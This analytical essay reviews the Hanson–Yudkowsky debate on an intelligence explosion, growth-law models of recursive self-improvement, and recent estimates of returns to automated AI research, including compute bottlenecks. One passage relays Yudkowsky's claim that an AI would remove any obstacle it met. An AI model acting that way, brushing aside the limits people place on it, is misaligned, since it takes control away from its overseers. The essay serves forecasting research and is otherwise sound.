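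Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure of 36 months. He thought the old trend should be a floor, and that progress would far exceed it once the researchers were machines. Signals in nerve cells travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he considered it physically possible for a mind to run a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe it would still need 18 months to produce the next chip.

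But producing a chip also requires a factory. If half of the 18 months goes to thinking and half to building and testing, a millionfold increase in thinking speed cuts the doubling time only to nine months. Both naive answers are therefore wrong in this example.

Yudkowsky also argued that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have achieved less than exponential improvement, which is false. That would follow if research effort had been constant, but it grew. The American economy, for example, kept growing with an *r* that Bloom and colleagues put at about 0.3, too low for an explosion. The argument works better for chips, where *r* is about 5. Allowing for the growing number of chip researchers increases the time to infinite speed only from 26 months to 32, if the researchers are limited only by thinking speed.

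The trend may also include some of the feedback already, because engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes a thought experiment to find out how much. Suppose Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. If their progress changed a great deal, the historical trend would contain much of the feedback, and a forecaster who added it would count it twice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he couldn't answer the question because he didn't work at Intel.

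### Hanson's case for tested ideas

Nobody has measured the difficulty of improving a chip except by how long engineers took to do it, so someone who is free to choose a curve for "difficulty" can get almost any forecast from it. Hanson objected to forecasts built on such quantities. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should first test them on familiar cases and apply only those that work there to distant ones.

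Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better if they ask when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips. Hanson counted perhaps four occasions when a faster mode of growth began: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From these he forecast in 2008 that the next change would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. This was a bold forecast, since the economy now doubles about every 15 years. In 1998 he had predicted a doubling time of between a month and a year. Four cases are too few to determine such a figure precisely.

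The debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with a closer comparison. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He then describes a real team that resembled it, led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

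Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term. The term does describe a real difference, since Engelbart's team couldn't redesign the brains that did most of the work. But Yudkowsky offered no way to measure recursivity, so Hanson couldn't check whether it distinguished past successes from past failures.

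### Yudkowsky's case for causes

Yudkowsky thinks surface trends mix effort, skill and difficulty. Even the steadiness of Moore's law might be partly deliberate, because Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. A forecast should therefore model how researchers turn effort into progress, then change the researchers in that model.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what machines would change. Hanson modelled an economy of emulations, software copies of human brains, in which anyone with enough computers can quickly create more skilled workers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities, in which the same computing power runs larger, faster or better-designed minds. He expected each of these to be worth more than extra copies. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true, and no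 number of chimpanzees can do a human scientist's work. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean considering it negligible, since every model leaves something out. Yudkowsky accepted this but said these omissions all made the forecast too low.

That is a good argument about direction, but a growth model also needs an estimate of how much extra research a slightly better-designed mind would do. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't provide one.

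Yudkowsky's best reply to the outside view was that people who use it choose different reference classes. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligent machines with the recent history of Moore's law, and Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry. An online commenter grouped it with predictions of a new world, none of which had come true. Choosing among these classes requires a theory of which similarities matter, and that theory is usually untested. Hanson's side can answer that causal models allow even more choices. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but thought people could at least examine a proposed cause and look for evidence of it.

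Hanson's emulations now look less likely to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, and treats Christiano as the main defender of gradual change since 2018. Machine learning's lead weakens Hanson's scenario more than his method, because his list of growth modes doesn't depend on which technology starts the next one.

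### Below evolution's curve at every point

To use the hominid record in a forecast, Yudkowsky had to connect natural selection with engineering. He argued that at every level of intelligence, improvement should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. Engineers can plan several steps ahead, but each step in natural selection must be useful immediately, which is why freely rotating wheels are extremely rare in living things even though they work very well. He asked readers to imagine that every 2 percent improvement in car engines had taken a thousand generations to spread and had only a 4 percent chance of spreading at all.

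Even if he is right, this limits only how hard the work is for engineers, and it could still get harder as they progress. Suppose evolution spent 100 units of effort reaching the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and another 10 reaching ours, while engineers need one unit for the first stage and nine for the second. Engineers need less effort than evolution at both stages, but their second stage takes nine times as much effort as their first, while evolution's took a tenth as much.

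Yudkowsky considered a case like this, in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and 90 more to reach the human level. He said this was possible but would astonish him, because it requires a complicated irregularity for which there is no evidence. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their brain architecture. He compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and thought that engineers who could build the shared architecture should be able to add the rest.

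His conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the engineers' advantage over evolution doesn't shrink much between stages. In the example, it shrinks from a hundredfold to about 1.1-fold. Such shrinkage is plausible. If Christiano is right that evolution had barely selected for abilities such as designing technology before the hominids, the last stage took little effort because the easy improvements were still unused. Engineers who pursue those abilities from the start would use up the easy improvements early, so the last stage might not be easy for them.

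The comparison also has no common unit of effort. An analyst can move either curve up or down by choosing how many mutations count as one engineer-hour. Saying that engineers face lower difficulty then means little more than that they work faster in calendar time, which nobody disputes. Whether progress will accelerate depends on how difficulty changes from one stage to the next, which can't be settled by choosing a unit.

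### Why the fizzle converges

Yudkowsky's "fizzle" and "explosion" are the two extreme forecasts. The fizzle assumes that search spaces are so large that returns to work are logarithmic. A gain of *x* in one round then leads to a gain of log(*w* + *x*) in the next, where *w* is the work put in. The slope of this function is 1/(*w* + *x*). With *w* at 1,000, as in the earlier example, each change in the gain is about a thousandth of the previous one, which is why the gains settled almost at once.

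This convergence depends on each round starting again from *w* and adding only the latest gain, as if the AI redesigned itself from scratch every time. If the AI instead keeps every gain, reinvestment raises its ability from 1,000 to 1,007 to 1,014 and onward without limit. Growth is still slow, with the first doubling taking about 137 rounds and the second about 251.

Yudkowsky's evidence against the fizzle is that hominid brains reached our level of intelligence by growing about fourfold and becoming better organized, without having to grow a hundredfold. This is evidence against a rule that every equal step in ability requires ten times as much hardware, but not against a rule that every step requires ten times as much design effort, because nobody knows how much selection the hominids underwent.

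A fixed ceiling could also cause a fizzle. A reader points out in *Why AI May Not Foom* that a 25 percent efficient program can double its efficiency only twice. This limits how much an AI can gain by making one program more efficient at a fixed task, but the limit could be far off if current programs are very inefficient.

### What an explosion needs

Farmers, scientists and computer makers reinvested their gains but could not enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could do both and also improve its own algorithms, so Yudkowsky expected an explosion, with growth much faster than in any human economy. His scenario requires the AI to find large gains in software or in computing power it can rent immediately, because building a chip factory would add years to a round of improvement.

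Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction shows why the delay matters as much as the return. In the first artificial self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same ratio on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

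### Flatline or blow up?

In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed that when a system feeds its improvements back into itself, progress should "either flatline or blow up". Steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole. In a fuller version, quoted in *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he adds that steady growth is much more likely when the searcher stays roughly constant, as human brains did while people improved technology.

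Phil Goetz, a reader of the blog, called this the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He thought the intuition was convincing only if the process had no negative feedback anywhere, which seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky, who believed history had nearly ruled out diminishing returns, asked him for another plausible example of negative feedback. He said governments and bureaucracies might hold back human economies, but an AI wouldn't have them and would remove any obstacle it met. Goetz answered that societies and other systems grow until they are as complex as they can manage, so their problems grow with them. He asked for equations with specific numbers.

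A simple equation shows what is right in Yudkowsky's claim. Suppose the system's ability, *A*, grows at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and at first grows by 30 percent a year.

| Exponent *p* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 16 | Keeps rising by shrinking percentages |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 14 | 110 | Keeps rising by shrinking percentages |
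| 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 403 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 5.1 | 35 | 9,537 | Infinite after 33 years |
| 1.5 | 16 | Already infinite | Already infinite | Infinite after 6.7 years |

Exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1, but growth with a lower exponent never levels off. As with values of *r* close to 1, exponents from 0.9 to 1.1 give similar results over the first five years, so a system can grow fairly steadily for years even if *p* is not exactly 1.

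A reader raised a different objection in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, the post with the fuller version of the claim, asking how Yudkowsky could know that the keyhole was narrow when he had said that nobody could predict the course of such growth quantitatively. One answer was that a person can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. But a small gap makes a hit unlikely only if the asteroid could plausibly take many other paths. Similarly, calling steady growth unlikely requires a judgement about which laws of returns are plausible.

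*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that other laws allow a much wider range of growth between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If ability *A* improves at a speed *f*(*A*), it reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) over all higher levels is finite. When *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the integral is infinite, so ability never reaches infinity at a finite date, even though its growth eventually outpaces every exponential.

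Improvement also comes in rounds, such as training a new model. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year, so ability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the finite gain from each round. That would require the rounds to shorten quickly enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*² as long as the first, so that the tenth takes a hundredth as long, all the rounds together take only 1.64 times as long as the first. If the *n*th takes 1/*n* as long, the total time has no limit.

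A minimum length for each round is the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky asked Goetz to name. An AI might greatly shorten its experiments and training runs, but it probably couldn't make them instantaneous. If each round still multiplied ability by the same factor, growth would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter and then settle into a faster exponential. So growth could become steady without a special law of returns. It could still be dangerously fast, and Yudkowsky told another commenter that a limit far above anything we consider normal would confirm his prediction.

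### Letting history rule curves out

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its assumptions precisely enough that historical evidence could contradict them. In the first of three steps, each side would present its model as a set of curves relating cumulative investment to output. It would say which historical facts rule out which curves, and how likely and how regular it expected the curves to be before seeing those facts. The second step would put all positions into a common format, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. In the third, researchers would take a range of models wide enough to include something close to the truth, give simpler ones a higher prior probability, and update those probabilities on the historical evidence.

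The aim is to keep every combination of curves that is consistent with history, not only the one that fits best. The chip record, for example, is hard to reconcile with an *r* below 1, but it is consistent with both a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 0.2 and a *λ* of 0.5 with a *β* of 0.1, so a forecast should include both pairs. Yudkowsky also wanted modellers to check whether their method would have predicted a trend as steady as Moore's law. He expected the full exercise to give a few crude yes-or-no answers instead of dates.

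Later researchers have made most progress on the first step. Erdil and colleagues stated an equation and a prior and showed how far the evidence from each field changed it. But they analysed the fields separately and used a single family of equations, so their work is only a small part of the third step. The choice of family matters a great deal. Within the family in the table, an exponent above 1 always leads to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that in general the outcome depends on returns at every level still to come, so no finite record can confirm or exclude an explosion unless one assumes the form of the equation. The paper lists which laws of growth lead to infinity and which don't. This list is part of the table Yudkowsky wanted, but it lacks the historical evidence for and against each law.

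Recent models also tend to measure an AI's improvement by its efficiency, so a better system counts as more workers of the same ability. The paper calls the result a "labour explosion". Such models can be useful, but they leave out how much more a researcher discovers by becoming more intelligent, which is the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky.

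## A worked case: returns to effort in AI research

Suppose an AI company has software that can do all the work of its researchers, but the company can't buy more chips. In the simple reinvestment loop, its progress accelerates if *r* for AI software is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1.

The usual measure of output is the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If last year's methods took nine million chip-hours and this year's take three million, efficiency has tripled. A company can then train the same model for a third of the cost, or spend as much as before and get a better one. The number of artificial researchers that can run on a fixed stock of chips depends on the computing power needed to run a model rather than train it, but analysts have more data on training and usually assume that both requirements fall at similar rates.

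### How fast software improves

The most common estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Anson Ho and co-authors obtained it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to data on 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The data cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. At this rate, efficiency increases about 20,000-fold over nine years. Ho and co-authors credited the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

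Most later estimates are higher. Ho collected them in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay. In a December 2025 paper, he and others combined many benchmarks to put models on one scale. Their main method gives a sixfold gain per year, with intervals for different families of models that run from 2 to 50. Two other methods in the paper give 10 and 20. A statistical model by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors gives 3, with an interval from 2 to 40. The 2024 estimate has a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64 when recalculated with newer data. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold gain per year, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

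The intervals are wide because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and because AI models soon reach the top of each benchmark, which makes comparisons over long periods difficult. The statistical models also need strong assumptions. In one paper, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill argues that this could have made Ho's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

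The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The researcher measured ability as an average over ten benchmarks. For each level of ability, the researcher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less computing power than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median line shows a 16-fold efficiency gain per year, and a weighted average of the lines shows a 57-fold gain. Overall, the researcher expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

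The lines give very different rates. Computing requirements fell about twofold a year for models scoring at least 50 on the index, but 30,000-fold a year for those scoring at least 45. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that this spread shows the method is unreliable. The researcher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but replied that most of the results were still well above threefold a year.

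These figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability with fewer resources. Catch-up is easier than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took about 3 percent as much computing power to train. It needed so little only because BERT had already been trained. Catch-up rates are useful for forecasting how fast dangerous abilities will spread, but they would overstate *r* for a company at the frontier, which has no better model to copy.

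### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same percentage of computing power at every model size. Hans Gundlach and co-authors tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, the gain from a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, seemed to be the same at every scale.

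Training a larger model was enough to raise the transformer's advantage from 7.9 to 29. An analyst who measures efficiency at the frontier while companies build ever larger models could therefore record rapid software progress in a year without any new ideas, and credit researchers for it.

When Gundlach and co-authors extrapolated their results to the largest recent models, they estimated a total gain of over 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of it came from the transformer and from a later correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data. This conflicts with the 2024 estimate that the transformer accounted for only a fifth of the gain. But Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

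Holding the target fixed avoids counting these gains from scale. Tom Cunningham and co-authors report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, but the methods that work best for a model as small as GPT-2 may matter little for frontier models.

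They also describe an extreme case of scale dependence, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further adds nothing. If AI software worked this way, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon be unable to improve its models, whatever value of *r* its history suggested. But they point out that researchers may have favoured methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

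Better data probably also explains part of the gain. If efficiency had risen 10-fold a year, it would have grown a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Ho doubts that the models' designs differ enough to explain a gain that large. Companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text, and they pay specialist firms heavily for training data. One such firm, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. An analyst who counts the gains from better data as output should also count these firms' work as effort.

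### From efficiency to *r*

If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If effort quadruples instead, *r* is about 0.8. The growth rate of effort therefore determines which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

Cunningham and co-authors collected figures that can replace these illustrative rates. The staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year, research computing grows as fast as the world's stock of chips, and salaries get a weight of one third, combined effort triples every year.

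| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort grows 2-fold | *r* if effort grows 3-fold | *r* if effort grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 times | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency figures. If effort triples each year, Ho's range for efficiency growth, 2 to 50 times a year, gives an *r* between 0.6 and 3.6. Moving from 3 to 10 times a year only about doubles *r*, because *r* is a ratio of logarithms, though Ho writes that this change should raise estimates of *r* several-fold.

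The table also combines figures from different periods. The estimate of 3 times a year covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022 or 2023, when the companies were expanding unusually fast. If effort had grown by only 50 percent a year over the earlier period, *r* would be 2.7. The staff figures also count everyone a company hires, including salespeople, and a researcher who moves from a university to OpenAI increases OpenAI's headcount but not the field's. For these reasons, the effort behind the 2024 estimate may have grown by much less than threefold.

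### The Forethought estimate

The best-known attempt to adjust *r* for what the data leave out is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed constant.

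They gave most weight to the computer-vision estimate by Erdil and colleagues, which had a median *r* of 1.4. They also considered the other fields Erdil's team had studied, and made a rough estimate of *r* for algorithms of every kind. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, so *r* was around 4. They warned readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

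The vision estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. It uses Epoch AI's finding that efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, but OpenAI had found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. With the same growth in researchers, the slower rate would reduce *r* from 1.4 to about 0.8.

Eth and Davidson then made three adjustments.

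| Adjustment | Reason | Effect on *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Later improvements | Better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software multiply the gains from training | Up to twice as high |
| New abilities | Efficiency figures don't fully capture what older models could not do at all | Perhaps twice as high |
| Fixed hardware | Past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments | About half as high |

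The first two adjustments raised their best guess to between 1 and 4, and the third reduced it to between 0.5 and 2. These are judgements rather than measurements. The upward adjustments include extra output but not the extra people who produced it, such as those who wrote the supporting software or prepared the data for fine-tuning. Counting those people as effort would make the increase smaller, or eliminate it if their numbers had grown fast enough.

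The range from 0.5 to 2 covers very different futures. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 3, which was within the range before the hardware adjustment, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings would finish in under three months.

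No such series could continue indefinitely, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero but see no reason why the limit should lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research. People learn with far less computation than Eth and Davidson expect those systems to need, which suggests there is room to improve. They did not estimate the limit, so their range for *r* describes only the start of the process.

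They also considered the months it takes to train each new model. A 30-fold gain in efficiency could make the next training run a third as long and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. They therefore expect that training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it, but only if companies are willing to give up some capability for speed in every round.

### When experiments need computers

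The main objection to all these estimates is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company automates its research on a fixed stock of chips, it gets many more researchers but no more computing power for experiments.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. The crucial quantity in their model is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily a company can replace research computing with researchers. The table gives both inputs equal weight and shows how combined research effort changes when only the number of researchers increases.

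| *σ* | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Effort rises 1.98-fold | Effort rises 2-fold |
| 1 | Effort rises 10-fold | Effort rises 1,000-fold |
| 2 | Effort rises 30-fold | Effort rises 250,000-fold |

If *σ* is above 1, growth explodes when *r* is above 1, as in the simple loop. If *σ* is exactly 1, growth explodes when *r* multiplied by the researchers' share of effort is above 1. With a share of one third, *r* would have to exceed 3, so efficiency would have to grow more than 27-fold a year while effort tripled. Forethought's adjustment for fixed hardware amounts to assuming a share of one half. If *σ* is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and growth explodes only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

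To estimate *σ*, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper, computing and researchers are good substitutes. Comparing the price of computing with the amount used per researcher gave a *σ* of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When they assumed that experiments are useful only if they are close in size to a company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative *σ* is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

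The two versions give different results because the price of computing falls in one and rises in the other. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest models come to need ten times as many calculations, computing becomes cheaper but a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If we use the price of a calculation, this suggests that they substituted computing for other inputs as it became cheaper. If we use the price of a large experiment, it suggests that they spent more because other inputs couldn't easily replace computing.

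The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments, which the second version depends on, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

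The disagreement therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if experiments must always be a thousandth the size of the largest model, they will still need more computing power as that model grows. Artificial researchers would avoid the bottleneck only if they kept getting better at learning from small experiments or improved models without making them larger.

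There is some historical evidence for the sceptics' view. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has also described many ideas that worked in small models but failed in large ones. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to avoid large experiments, so the record is better evidence of how much computing power they used than of how much they needed.

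### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors roughly estimated how much AI systems would have to speed up this research to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, a model gains one point for each 17 percent increase in training computing power, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. They also assume that *r* is 1, which means that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself.

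For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of such tools was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold even with a fourfold figure that the paper describes as very likely too high.

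Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on uncertain inputs.

- If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, so 9 percent would be enough.
- If staff make up only a third of research effort, with a *σ* of 1, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 3 percent a point, which is too little in either case.
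- If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate is 19 percent a point, which would exceed the threshold if it applied to all research effort.

Cunningham and co-authors themselves think the return has been increasing, so an average since early 2025 is a poor guide to its present level.

Other company figures show rising use of AI, but they don't measure research output directly. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though some of the extra code may do the same thing in more lines. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated their own productivity gain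 at 1.4 to 2 times.

AI is also becoming a larger part of the effort. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who leaves out this AI work will count the resulting progress as a higher return to human researchers. Including it requires knowing how large the share was, because a share that grew 100-fold from a negligible level may still be small.

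METR has measured part of a returns curve for AI researchers more directly. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, each 1 percent gain took an estimated $2,500 of human labour. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements to the same program, so the agents had run out of ideas they could find while others remained. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and a more capable model might keep making progress for longer.

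Automating only some tasks could also cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process by 90 percent reduces the total to 55 percent of its original level, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50 percent. An analyst who measured *r* during the burst would expect an acceleration that the other process would prevent.

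*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, models better technology as both increasing the research each unit of computing power can do and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so those left to people can limit how much the others contribute. This improves on models in which a better AI is simply a cheaper worker. But the paper leaves out limits on computing for experiments and training, so it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

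### Data that would narrow *r*

The most useful figures would be the computing power used to train models released since 2024, because uncertainty about efficiency accounts for most of the range in *r*. Companies already have these figures. Cunningham and co-authors also ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on the last of these. With all three shares and their growth rates, an analyst could calculate growth in effort over the same years as growth in efficiency.

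Those records still wouldn't show what happens when the number of researchers grows but the supply of chips doesn't. Finding out would take randomized experiments like those Ho and Whitfill proposed, with labour varied as well as computing power. Cunningham and co-authors suggest making such experiments cheaper by using AI agents in place of people, or instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

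Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to tell the rival views apart. If researchers and computing power have equal weight, it raises effort by 33 percent when *σ* is 0.5 and by 46 percent when *σ* is 2. Differences in skill between teams could easily hide that gap. Cutting a team's computing power to a tenth would be more informative.

| *σ* | Effort with twice the researchers | Effort with a tenth of the computing power |
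|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 | 141 percent | 32 percent |
| 2 | 146 percent | 43 percent |

The teams would need to work on improvements that matter for large models, since a contest on small models would assume away the main objection. They would also need enough time to change how they work, because a team that has just lost most of its computers will at first plan the same experiments as before. Measuring depletion as well would take even longer, since the teams would have to continue until they had used up their easiest ideas.
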